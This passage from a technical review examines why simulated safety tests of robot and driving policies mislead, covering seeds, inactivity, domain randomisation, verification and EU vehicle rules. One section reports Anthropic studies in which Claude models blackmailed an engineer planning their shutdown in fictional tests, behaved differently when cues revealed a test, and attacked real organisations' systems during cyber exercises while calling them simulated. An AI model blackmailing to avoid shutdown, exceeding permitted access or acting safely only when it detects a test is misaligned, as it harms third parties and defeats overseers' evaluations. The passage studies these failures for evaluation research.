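| Same seed, first alone and then after ten other episodes | Identical episodes | State carries over between episodes |
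| Two different seeds | Different scenarios | Both seeds lead to the same scenario |

Repeating the training takes more computation, but it can change the conclusion. Tetteh and Fleming accidentally trained the CLIP method twice with the same settings, because an option they meant to test in the second set never took effect in MetaDrive. For the four training seeds on Hard that appear in both sets, CLIP's catastrophe rate was 23.0% in the first set and 34.5% in the second. The standard method's rate with the same seeds was 30.5%. Judged on these four seeds alone, CLIP would have seemed to reduce catastrophes by 7.5 percentage points in the first set and to increase them by 4 in the second.

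Researchers can check for this by training a second set of policies without changing anything. An improvement no larger than the difference between the two sets is weak evidence. On Hard, the main evidence for an improvement is still the interval across training seeds given earlier. The accidental second set also shows why a training program should record the settings it used as well as the ones the researcher requested.

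### Low cost from hardly moving

In the racing task, FormulaOne, a car has to reach seven goals in turn along a walled track. Each step of contact with a barrier costs 1, so a car can keep its cost low by staying near the start. Tetteh and Fleming reported in June that only their CLIP method kept its cost within the budget of 25 while earning substantial reward, 31.8 on average. The standard constrained methods earned almost nothing, and the researchers pointed out that these had met the budget by ceasing to make progress.

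The reward of 31.8 included CLIP's extra reward, which the car collects at every step for images that resemble safe driving, even if it makes no progress. In a simpler version of the method, this extra reward averaged 0.0635 per step, or 63.5 over an episode of 1,000 steps. The total training reward was 63.8, so about 0.3 came from driving itself. When the researchers tested the main method in June without the extra reward, it earned 0.07 on average, compared with 0.10 for the standard method. Reaching the first goal would have earned 10.

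In September, Tetteh and Fleming measured how far the cars went. They ran 1,000 episodes with 20 saved policies, and no car reached the first goal. Across six training methods, mean cost rose with distance travelled, with a correlation of 0.98. Distance was not the only influence, since cars trained with four of the methods travelled similar average distances, between 1.9 and 2.3 units, but had mean costs ranging from 15.7 to 38.9.

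Inactivity may also account for part of the improvement on MetaDrive Hard. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and a reward below 20, a sign of little progress, compared with 5.2% for the standard method. None of these episodes can be a catastrophe. Excluding them raises the catastrophe rate from 19.4% to 27.2% with CLIP and from 31.6% to 33.3% with the standard method, which narrows the gap from 12.2 points to 6.2. This is only a rough correction, because a car may be more likely to stay still in the most dangerous scenarios, and excluding those could affect the two methods differently.

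Average reward adds almost no information about progress. It rose from −653 to −468 on Hard, but across 36 trained policies its correlation with cost was −0.995. A tester should report distance or arrivals next to cost, or count a missed goal as a failure, as GS and colleagues do. It also helps to score a policy that does nothing, because if a stationary car has as low a cost as the trained one, the cost is not evidence of skilful driving.

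In the racing experiments, one training run had saved only its initial, untrained policy, and the researchers at first scored it with the trained ones. This raised its group's mean cost from 21.6 to 117.1. Comparing each policy's test cost with the last cost recorded in its training run would have exposed the mistake, because for this policy the two were 308 and 47.

The other problem was the choice of baseline. The main CLIP method had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%, compared with 2.5% for a standard policy trained with matching settings and 18.3% for one trained with fewer updates and a different starting penalty. CLIP therefore looked 5.5 percentage points worse or 10.3 points better, depending on the comparison. Neither difference is reliable, because each standard group had only two or three policies, but a developer should at least train both methods with the same settings.

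### Training towards the test

Test scenarios can leak into training by accident, but developers also deliberately train on similar cases to correct a failure that the test revealed. If the score then rises, the policy may have improved generally or only on cases of that kind. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, tried to distinguish between these two explanations.

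In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average over three such tests. The researchers generated thousands of similar situations and trained the model on responses in which it did not misbehave. They also tried different training data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

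| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Similar situations, with ethical reasoning, larger set | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users about dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on situations like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. A model trained on advice did as well on the original tests with 1/28 of the data, and it had the best overall result on an older version of the audits.

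One released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fits the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on situations resembling the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in very different situations, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which had no such training. The models also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence than this comparison.

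The developer then needs a new test, as happens when scenarios from a shifted driving test are used in training. The new test also stops being separate from training once developers start adjusting the training to improve the model's score on it. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their audits cover a finite set of failures, so even a model that does well on both kinds of test may misbehave in situations that neither includes.

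### Tests that a policy can recognise

A policy may also behave differently because something in the test reveals that it is a test. Suppose that in training, a delivery robot loses reward for speeding only when a roadside camera is in view, so it learns to slow down near cameras. If the tester films every test with the same kind of camera, the robot won't speed in any test, even if the streets, weather and traffic exactly match those in use.

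Let $z$ stand for such a cue and write the crash probability as $p_\pi(c,z)$. With the same distribution $q$ of all other conditions, the test can still be wrong by

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim q}\big[p_\pi(c,z_{\text{use}})-p_\pi(c,z_{\text{test}})\big].$$

More episodes with the camera present do not reduce this error. The tester has to run the same contexts with and without the cue.

Language models can respond to cues far subtler than a camera, including statements in their instructions about the situation. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The task was to break into a machine on a closed practice network and retrieve hidden text. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them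 connected.

At first, Anthropic took the models' written reasoning largely at face value. The models had repeatedly described the internet as simulated, so the company concluded that they had attacked real targets believing these were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and judged that the models had discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real. It also added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed because it overlooked a set of runs with internet access.

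The clearest measurement comes from an internal research model. While it was working out whether the internet was real, its written reasoning treated 31% of the evidence as a sign that it was. When researchers showed each piece of evidence by itself to a separate copy of the model, the copy treated 66% as a sign that the internet was real. The original model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company, but this was partly luck. When the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It never backed off when they replaced the real company name with a fictional one, and it always did when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real.

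Changing one cue at a time also showed that realism was not the deciding factor for every model. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that a website belonged to a real company but assumed that the site was part of the exercise. These are the shares of replays in which it continued to interact with the site, including by only reading pages:

| Change to the replay | Continued |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
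| Notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Explicit instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

If the researchers had varied only the evidence of realism, they would have missed the cue that changed this model's behaviour, which was whether it had permission.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted such behaviour. None of its cybersecurity exercises had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that could not be solved within the permitted limits. This is the same kind of omission as leaving wet floors out of the warehouse robot's test.

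### Where the comparison with crash rates stops

In both fields, a failure rate describes the situations in the test, and training on those situations can lower it without making the system much safer elsewhere. Changing one condition at a time is a remedy in both. A language model's failure rate is harder to interpret because the test situations are usually not drawn from a stated distribution. A driving tester can measure how often roads are wet, but nobody knows how often situations like those in the blackmail tests, which were deliberately built to tempt the model, arise in use. A misbehaviour rate of 1% on those tests therefore does not mean that one conversation in a hundred will go wrong. Similarly, three incidents in 141,006 runs do not give the chance of an attack when a model has internet access, because the review covered runs in which access was merely possible.

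Long runs add another difficulty. If the research model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. If its decisions are strongly correlated, a run that continues past the first few chances to stop might never end by itself. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. Testers of driving policies can face the same problem when one drive contains repeated hazards, but they can usually run many whole episodes and count the results, whereas the runs in these incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

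The comparison is weakest on what counts as a failure. A simulated car that hits a simulated wall has crashed, whether or not its software could tell that the wall was simulated. When a language model attacks a simulated company, the attack harms nobody, and the same model might have refused to attack a real one. It might also have attacked a real company while describing it as simulated, as happened in the incidents. Anthropic built a simulated version of the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public code repository. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models took these actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right in this test, so the 30% figure could overstate or understate how often they would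 do the same to a real target.

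## Do results from randomised simulation hold on real machines?

A simulated test can rank policies in the wrong order, as it did for a bicycle robot that raced down a forest trail in 2026. Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, trained the robot's policies entirely in simulation. For most of them, the simulator added sensor noise, varied friction, mass and centre of mass, and pushed the robot every few seconds. The researchers trained one policy without any of this randomisation, then compared it with two randomised policies on simulated trails. The test had no randomisation and used 4,000 robots at each level of difficulty. One randomised policy had lost reward for leaving the trail during training, while the other's training episodes had ended when it left the trail. The table shows the share of robots that survived.

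| Difficulty | No randomisation in training | Randomised, reward lost off the trail | Randomised, episode ended off the trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 95% | 94% | 91% |
| 2 | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| 3 | 97% | 92% | 88% |
| 4 | 94% | 86% | 82% |
| 5 (hardest) | 88% | 78% | 70% |

In simulation, the policy trained without randomisation survived best at every level, but on the real robot, policies trained that way vibrated strongly and fell at once. A developer who chose a policy by its survival in simulation would therefore have picked the only kind that could not ride on the real robot.

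The experiment doesn't show which part of the randomisation prevented the vibrations, because the researchers switched off the noise and the varied physics together. It also doesn't show whether a randomised test would have exposed the problem, because they tested all three policies with randomisation off.

### 79 runs on a real trail

On the last day of outdoor testing, Jenelten and colleagues used a policy that had trained for longer, on 1,000 generated trails. In simulation it survived 99% of runs on the easiest trails and 91% on the hardest. The robot made 79 runs on the real trail, a 969-metre route in Zurich, over four days in April and May, and only two ended with it still standing. Six selected runs together covered almost the whole trail at an average of 3.26 metres per second, but at least four of them must have ended in a fall.

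The median run covered about 74 metres, excluding one day that the researchers cut short. If the risk of falling were the same on every metre, the robot would fall on about 29% of stretches as long as the 36-metre simulated trails. In simulation, it fell on between 1% and 9% of trails. This comparison is rough, because the simulated trails had no trees and the robot's software changed between test days. Jenelten and colleagues say they have no like-for-like comparison for the outdoor trail.

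The runs are more informative about why the robot fell. The researchers sorted 67 falls by their main cause:

| Main cause | Falls |
|---|---|
| Left the trail | 23 |
| Wheel slipped | 20 |
| Hit a narrow obstacle, such as a root or thin trunk | 14 |
| Vegetation distorted the robot's map of the ground | 10 |

The policy receives ground heights at points 20 centimetres apart, so it often cannot detect a root or a thin trunk before hitting it. Tall grass and overhanging branches appeared in its map as solid walls. Randomising friction or mass does not prepare a policy for either problem.

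Slipping is more surprising, because the simulator did vary friction, from 0.5 to 1.2. But it set each robot's friction only once, at the start of the simulation, whereas grip on a gravel trail changes from one metre to the next. The range may therefore have been adequate but the sampling unrealistic.

The trail also changed. On 8 April, the robot's vision system marked 3% of the path it drove as impassable. By 24 April, new leaves, flowers and patchy shade had raised this to 12%, and the median run on the lower trail was only 25 metres. The researchers retrained the vision system on new footage and added a method for filling gaps in the map, and runs then became longer again. Before the last test day they also widened the randomisation ranges slightly, but the distance the robot covered before falling did not change significantly.

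All of these runs were on one trail, with several versions of the software. They are good evidence of what the simulator left out, but they do not give a crash rate for any one policy or for other trails.

### Widening the ranges of an incomplete simulator

Domain randomisation varies the parameters in a simulator's equations but does not add effects that the equations omit. As and colleagues trained a policy to drive a small race car with a simplified model of its motion, then tested it in a more detailed simulator that included tyre forces and motor dynamics. They widened the training range of the throttle parameter in steps from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The policy exceeded its cost budget in the detailed simulator whichever range it was trained on, because the simple model cannot reproduce a sliding tyre at any value of that parameter.

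Averaging over robots hides the ones on which a policy does badly, just as averaging over episodes hides the bad episodes. A policy can meet its budget on average over all the simulated robots and still exceed it every day on the one robot a company buys.

As and colleagues also constructed an example in which randomised training produces an unsafe policy even though every simulator is close to reality. An agent chooses one of two actions and then moves to one of two states, where it stays permanently. Each step in the first state brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while steps in the second bring neither. A cost $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $0.99^t$, so reaching the first state adds a total cost of $0.99+0.99^2+\dots=99$.

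In every simulator, the first action leads to the costly state with probability 0.5 + ε and the second with probability 0.5. In reality, both probabilities are higher by ε. With ε = 0.05 and a budget of 54.45, the costs are:

| | Chance of costly state, simulated | Chance of costly state, real | Cost, simulated | Cost, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 55% | 60% | 54.45 | 59.40 |
| Second action | 50% | 55% | 49.50 | 54.45 |

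1. In simulation, both actions meet the budget.
2. The first action earns more reward, so training selects it.
3. In reality, the first action costs 59.40 and breaks the budget, while the second would have met it exactly.

The same thing happens for any positive ε up to 0.25. Drawing more simulators does not help, because they all err in the same direction by the same amount.

The example is deliberately extreme because the selected policy has no spare margin in simulation, but constrained training often favours such policies. An error of 5 percentage points in a single step adds almost 5 units of cost because its effects last for the rest of the episode.

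### Charging for uncertainty

The remedy that As and colleagues propose, SPiDR, adds a safety charge wherever the simulator may be wrong. It rests on an upper bound for the real cost of a policy. Let $D(s,a)$ be the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $L$ be the most that future cost can change per unit of distance between states. With discount factor $\gamma$ (0.99 in the example), the bound is equivalent to

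$$C_{\text{real}}\le C_{\text{sim}}+\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t+1}L\,D(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

In the two-action example, the simulator is wrong only at the first step, where $D$ is 0.05 and $L$ is 100. The extra term is 0.99 × 100 × 0.05, or 4.95, which is exactly the amount by which the simulated cost was too low. If training had added this term to the cost, the first action's cost would have exceeded the budget and the policy would have chosen the second action.

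Nobody can calculate $D$ without data from the real machine. SPiDR therefore replaces it with the disagreement among simulators. At each step of training, it gives the same state and action to several simulators with different physical parameters, computes the variance $v(s,a)$ of the next states they predict, and trains the policy on

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a).$$

The policy learns to avoid situations in which small changes in physics lead to very different outcomes, such as when a four-legged robot is about to stumble. In simulated tests, eight simulators were enough to keep the cost within budget, and using 32 lengthened training only slightly.

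Disagreement between simulators is an imperfect substitute for error, because simulators that share a mistake can agree. In the two-action example, the simulators are identical and the only variance comes from chance. This variance is about 0.25 for either action, so the penalty cuts the budget by the same amount whichever action the policy takes. An engineer would need to set $\lambda$ to 19.8 to get the required cut of 4.95. A smaller value would still allow the policy to take the first action some of the time, and a larger one would leave no policy within the budget. The guarantee therefore assumes that $\lambda$ is large enough, that reality is close to the mixture of simulators, and that future cost changes smoothly between states.

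As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, running five trials per policy on the car and ten on the robot. On the robot, each step in which a joint came close to its limit had a cost of 1. Plain domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines, while SPiDR met it on both. The car trained with SPiDR also earned more reward, because it drove more slowly and did not overshoot its target. The simpler approach of training the car with a lower budget reduced the real cost, but even a training budget of zero did not bring it within the original budget.

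The procedure for choosing $\lambda$ starts with a large value on the real machine, then lowers it until the real cost is close to the budget. The first deployment can be safe without any real data if the initial value is large enough. After that, the close match between real cost and budget comes partly from tuning on the same machine, so it does not show that the simulator predicted the cost.

Another comparison, on the Go1, also supports randomised training. SPiDR completed every trial, whereas an existing robust method trained in a single standard simulator followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. The two methods differ in other ways, so randomisation may not explain the whole difference, but As and colleagues think the existing method fell mainly because it was trained without randomisation.

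### How wide should the ranges be?

Wide ranges are more likely to include the real machine, but they can make a policy slower, as they did with the racing drones. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) start with a narrow range and widen it until the trained system no longer flags data from the real machine as unfamiliar.

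Their system contains several critics, networks that estimate the future reward of an action. Training makes the critics agree on data from the current range and disagree on data slightly beyond it. The researchers then record a few runs of the real robot under an older policy they already consider safe. If the critics disagree strongly about these recordings, the real robot probably lies outside the range, so the researchers widen the range and continue training. They deploy the new policy only when the disagreement falls below a threshold.

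On ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, Danesh and colleagues used ten such recordings. The first policy had trained with the mass of the robot's body varied by up to 1 kilogram either way:

| Range of added mass | Result |
|---|---|
| −1 to +1 kg | Disagreement above the threshold, policy rejected |
| −3 to +3 kg | Disagreement below the threshold, policy accepted |
| −5 to +5 kg | The simulator's default, wider than the check required |

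The rejected policy had walked stably in simulation, so it would have passed a nominal test. The researchers widened the friction range in the same way. The accepted policy then completed every 60-second trial on concrete, carpet and polished terrazzo, including trials with a 3-kilogram load, without a fall or an overheated motor.

These trials support the decision to accept the second policy, but they do not show that the check was right to reject the first, which might also have walked safely. To find out how often the check rejects safe policies, somebody would have to run rejected policies on a real robot, which is the risk the check is meant to avoid.

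The theory behind this kind of offline check, which uses recordings in place of live trials, assumes that the recordings represent the conditions of use. It also assumes that rewards and movements change smoothly with the robot's state and physical parameters, though Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that real contact with the ground can break this condition. They prove only that low disagreement among the critics is necessary for the real robot to be within the range, not that it is sufficient. The critics may agree by coincidence unless training has covered every relevant combination of parameters.

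Changing a physical parameter that has no effect on the robot's movement leaves the correct reward estimates unchanged. This contradicts their claim that any change in the physical parameters must change those estimates by at least a minimum amount, which would make every change detectable in principle. Their proof derives this minimum from a result that limits only how large the change can be. The check may still work well in practice, but this argument does not guarantee it.

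### A thousand simulated tests and a walking robot

Another way to prepare a policy is to correct its unsafe actions during training. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) does this with a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. In the simplest task, where a disc moves around a flat area, $h$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. A filter limits the disc's approach speed to $\alpha h$. If $\alpha$ were 2 per second, the disc could approach at up to 2 metres per second from 1 metre away, but only 0.5 metres per second from 25 centimetres. The training reward also falls whenever the filter corrects an action, so the policy learns to choose actions that need no correction.

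The researchers compared several versions in 1,000 random layouts. They then added a random error to every movement, with a typical size of 20% of the maximum speed. The table shows how often the disc reached its goal. It includes results with random errors for three of the versions.

| Training | Filter in use during the test? | Success, exact movements | Success, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
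| Filter and reward | Yes | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Filter and reward | No | 92.7% | 91.7% |
| Reward only | No | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Filter only | Yes | 98.8% | – |
| Filter only | No | 38.7% | – |
| Neither | No | 51.4% | – |

A drop from 92.7% to 91.7% in 1,000 tests could easily be chance. The 4.3-point drop with the reward alone is harder to attribute to chance. But the policies in the last column had trained with the same kind of error, so the test was not shifted for them.

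Removing the filter caused the largest change. A policy that had trained with only the filter's protection succeeded in 98.8% of tests with the filter. Without it, the policy succeeded in 38.7%, less often than a policy that had never had a filter. It had apparently learned to rely on the filter's corrections. A developer therefore has to test the policy together with the software that will run alongside it in use.

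Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with the filter and the reward, and ran it without the filter. It walked around obstacles even when its commands would have sent it into them, and it climbed several kinds of stairs indoors and outdoors. On steps 30 centimetres high, the robot caught its feet and stumbled when it used a policy trained without the method, but it climbed up and down with the new policy. The paper gives no number of trials, so these results show that the robot can do these things but not how often it fails. The 1,000 tests don't show this either, because they tested a disc, which has no legs and cannot fall over.

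### Does a simulated failure rate predict the real one?

In the bicycle and Go1 experiments, policies trained in a single standard simulator fell on real hardware, while policies with randomised training often did not. These results support randomised training as a way to produce a policy, but they don't show that randomised tests are a good way to measure one. To test that, researchers have to measure the same policy's failure rate in simulation and on the real machine, under matching conditions.

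Jenelten and colleagues did this for one policy on an indoor course with a slalom, a ramp, a gap of 1.2 metres and a staircase. Cameras around the room tracked the robot's position, so errors in its own vision could not affect the results. The policy succeeded in 99% of simulated runs, again without randomisation, and in 8 of 10 real ones. If the real failure rate were also 1%, the probability of two or more failures in ten runs would be only 0.4%, so the simulated failure rate was almost certainly too low. Ten runs are too few to estimate the real rate precisely, but with 95% confidence for each limit, it was at least 3.7% and at most 51%.

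Even this comparison may make the simulator look more reliable than it would be for a new course, because the researchers had spent several months adjusting the randomisation and the course until the policy avoided three failures that had appeared only on the real robot. In one of these, the rear wheel sometimes struck the edge of the staircase. The simulated robot could carry on afterwards, but on the real one such impacts burst tyres and broke rims and even carbon frames. Runs that would have destroyed the real robot had therefore counted as successes in simulation.

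The same simulator can predict one quantity much better than another. On a flat indoor circuit, a different policy took 6.1 seconds per lap in simulation and 6.85 in reality, an average speed only 11% lower. It also completed 130 laps in a row. Small errors in the physics have a limited effect on average speed because it depends on the whole lap, but a fall can depend on a fraction of a second, for example on the robot's angle just as it leaves a ramp.

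Danesh and colleagues instead predict a policy's reward in the target environment from how much its critics' value estimates differ on data from that environment. In simulated tests with a four-legged walker of varying mass, policies with smaller differences earned more reward. The relation was strong, but the target was another simulation, and the tests measured reward, not crashes. Reward also rose and the differences shrank as training went on, so part of the relation may reflect training progress rather than an ability to identify unsafe policies.

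A researcher who has failure rates for many policies could calculate the correlation between the simulated and real rates. A high correlation would show that the simulator ranks policies well, but not that its rates are right. If five policies fail in 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of simulated runs and in 11%, 12%, 13%, 14% and 15% of real ones, the correlation is perfect, but every simulated rate is 10 percentage points too low.

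A low correlation can be misleading too, because real trials are few. Suppose the true failure rates of a group of policies average 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a simulator predicts each one exactly. If the researcher measures each real rate in $n$ trials, the expected correlation is about

$$\frac{0.10}{\sqrt{0.10^2+\dfrac{0.20\times0.80-0.10^2}{n}}}.$$

With ten trials per policy, this is only 0.63, even though the simulator is perfect. With 100 trials it rises to 0.93. Most of the hardware tests described here used ten or fewer trials per policy, or have no reported count. Tests with so few trials can reveal a policy that falls immediately, but they can barely distinguish a good simulator from a mediocre one.

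## Which evaluation protocol keeps a safety claim within its evidence?

Trials on real machines are usually too few to show how often a policy fails, so most safety claims rest on simulated tests. A developer who can run the simulator without limit can keep adjusting a policy until it does well in the test, often without noticing that the adjustments improve nothing else. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues called this evaluation overfitting in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011). An overfitted program does well in the test but not in the range of conditions that the test is meant to represent. In their extreme example, a designer writes the best solution to the MountainCar task into a program, which then beats every program that has to learn the task. They had already criticised the habit of reporting tuned scores from very few environments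 in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (2009).

Whiteson and colleagues proposed drawing the test environments from a stated distribution, separately from those used for tuning. They tried this by comparing three learning programs on altered versions of MountainCar and two other standard tasks. The alterations rescaled and distorted the sensor readings, so the range of readings differed greatly between environments. One program adapted to the range it observed, another used a single range wide enough for every environment, and a third received the correct range each time. For each program and task, they tried 3,024 configurations on 25 tuning environments and ran the best one on 100 others. The adaptive program clearly beat the fixed-range program on all three tasks and roughly matched the one given the correct ranges. Adapting would have brought no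 advantage in a single environment, because a designer could have looked up the range. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledged that they had designed the distribution to favour the adaptive program.

Later papers gave similar warnings. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) called for agreed protocols to detect overfitting. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) re-examined an earlier comparison of two algorithms and found that the comparison's design had led to misleading conclusions. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) said that common practice still risked overfitting to benchmark tasks.

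### The protocol in order

These steps combine the separate precautions against a misleading crash rate:

1. Write the claim before testing, including the operating domain, the definition of a failure, the highest acceptable failure rate and the confidence level. Otherwise the developer can redefine a crash or drop a condition after seeing the results.
2. Freeze the policy together with any shield or filter that will run alongside it, and record the version. This prevents a test of one system from supporting a claim about another.
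3. Use separate contexts for training, tuning and the final test, and check the simulator's logs for overlap. Tuning includes choosing among training seeds. Without this separation, memorised layouts or a lucky choice can make the final failure rate too low.
4. Fix the conditions and the number of episodes and training seeds, so that nobody can stop the test at a favourable moment.
5. Run four kinds of test. The nominal test provides a baseline, held-out contexts reveal memorisation, shifted contexts show which changes the policy cannot handle, and a search looks for failures too rare for random sampling to find.
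6. Count an episode as failed if the policy crashes or does not complete its task, so that a car that never moves cannot pass.
7. Report an upper confidence bound for each condition, and give the evaluation gap next to the two crash rates behind it. A single average can hide a dangerous condition.
8. List the factors that the test left at their default values. Readers may otherwise assume that the test varied them.
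9. Record contexts and failures in use, and revise the claim when they disagree with it. No simulated test can measure how far its own distribution differs from deployment.

If the developer changes the policy after seeing the final results, the old test contexts count as tuning contexts, and the new version needs fresh test contexts.

### Verification before deployment

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds several of these steps into training. Its policies learn to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a quadrotor drone to a target. The operating domain consists of a region of starting states, such as positions, speeds and angles, and a random process that generates disturbances. The region is an ellipsoid, and its first version comes from a classical controller that is provably safe under a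 simplified model.

The method, called Curr-ES, alternates between training and verification:

1. It trains a policy on selected starting states by trying random changes to the network and moving towards those that score better.
2. It tests the policy on newly drawn scenarios. A scenario counts as a failure if the policy breaks a safety limit or earns clearly less reward than its promised minimum.
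3. If it finds failures, it adds them to the training scenarios, retrains the policy and restarts verification from scratch.
4. When a policy passes, the method enlarges the region along one axis and repeats the process. If no policy passes in a larger region, it returns to the last verified one.

A pass means that, with 99% confidence, at most 1% of scenarios from the stated distribution end in failure. A fixed-length test would need 459 scenarios without a failure to support this claim. Curcio and colleagues compared their policies with four versions of SAC, a standard training algorithm, all trained with domain randomisation. The table shows the estimated probability of breaking a safety limit.

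| Method | Cart-pole, first region | Cart-pole, enlarged | Quadrotor, first region | Quadrotor, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curr-ES, with or without training noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 13.7% | 20.2% | 8.6% | 18.7% |
| SAC with a reward for stability | 2.6% | 7.2% | 5.3% | 15.0% |
| SAC with a penalty on safety costs | 2.6% | 7.1% | 47.6% | 54.1% |
| SAC correcting a classical controller | 5.0% | 8.4% | 14.6% | 40.7% |

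All the SAC policies had reached similar rewards by the end of training, so their learning curves gave little warning of these differences.

The enlarged region is 6.14 times the size of the initial one for the cart-pole and 224 times for the quadrotor. These figures exaggerate the difference between the tasks because growth multiplies across dimensions, and the cart-pole's state has four while the quadrotor's has twelve. If the figures are ratios of volume, which the method is designed to maximise, both regions grew by an average of about 57% along each axis.

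Curr-ES also restarts verification after each failure, and repeated attempts make a misleading pass more likely. To keep 99% confidence across 20 planned attempts, a pass would require 757 scenarios without a failure instead of 459.

On real hardware, Curcio and colleagues ran only their own policies and the classical controller. The cart-pole policy trained with sensor and action noise settled within 1.2 to 1.7 seconds from three starting positions, with and without a powerful fan blowing on it. On the quadrotor, the classical controller failed when the fan was on, while both learned policies finished the course. These runs do not give a failure rate. They cannot show that verification identifies the policies that work on hardware, because none of the policies tested there had failed verification.

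Policies saved after the first stage of training are a better check because they had passed verification on the smaller region. The cart-pole policy trained without noise failed to stabilise the pole, and neither quadrotor policy completed its course in a more detailed simulator. Their certificates could still be correct, because they covered only the smaller region and the original simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer. This is plausible, but the final policies had also trained for longer and on harder scenarios, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of region size.

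### What the rules for driverless vehicles require

EU law requires authorities to vary the test. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval, the official check a vehicle model must pass before sale. The manufacturer declares the limits of its automated driving system, and the authority "shall define different combinations of test parameters", such as the vehicle's speed, the type and position of an obstacle, and the curvature of the lane. The authority must record its choices so that others can repeat the test.

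The clause requires sufficient coverage of scenarios and conditions. It does not address tuning to the test, but it can make tuning harder, because a manufacturer can know the list of scenarios without knowing the values the authority will choose. The clause does not require the authority to draw those values at random.

Other parts of the regulation resemble steps in the protocol:

- The approved software carries an identifier, which has to change if an update alters the function of the system in a way that matters for approval.
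- The manufacturer must show that the vehicle remains safe in conditions that lie within the operating domain but that nobody tested.
- The vehicle must not increase risk compared with manual driving, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario.
- The tests also cover excessive caution. The vehicle should not block traffic by stopping too often, or brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a small branch.
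- The manufacturer has to monitor and report safety in use.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added tests in March 2026 for cars that park themselves without a driver. One test lists eight places for a small obstacle, including behind a curve and at the top of a ramp, and the authority may add further conditions. In another, testers "randomly" place objects that are hard for the sensors to detect, such as reflective ones, in the car's path. The authority sets the pass criteria and can require additional scenarios.

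The global rules approved in June 2026 include a shared validation method, according to UN News. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, identifies the new rule as UN Regulation 185 and summarises two proposals made during drafting. In an explanation the European Commission proposed in April, assessors may select scenarios using the manufacturer's safety claims and may test inside, at the edge of or outside the operating domain. SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed letting assessors request changes to starting conditions, parameter ranges and the environment. Both are proposals about what assessors may do, so neither establishes a duty to vary parameters, and they leave it unclear how far the rule obliges authorities to vary scenarios.

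### From 200 clean runs to a claim

The hypothetical delivery car described earlier, which meets a van pulling out in every episode, shows how much the protocol changes a claim. Suppose its developer tests it 200 times on one training street on a dry day, with every factor at the middle of its range, and reports "no crashes in 200 runs". With 95% confidence, the crash rate is at most 1.5% for that street on that kind of day. Even this bound is too low if the runs are nearly identical.

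Under the protocol, the developer first writes down the claim that, in each condition, at most 1% of encounters with the van end in contact with a vehicle or kerb, or in a timeout after 90 seconds. The developer then uses a set of tuning streets to pick one of five trained policies, freezes it, and tests it on streets it has never driven. The bounds below all hold at once across the nine conditions, with 95% confidence.

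| Condition | Episodes | Crashes | Timeouts | Bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training street, dry day, middle values | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.52% |
| New streets, dry day | 5,250 | 3 | 1 | 0.24% |
| New streets, dry night | 1,750 | 3 | 0 | 0.62% |
| New streets, wet day | 3,000 | 7 | 5 | 0.80% |
| Wet night, a new combination | 2,000 | 33 | 5 | 2.8% |
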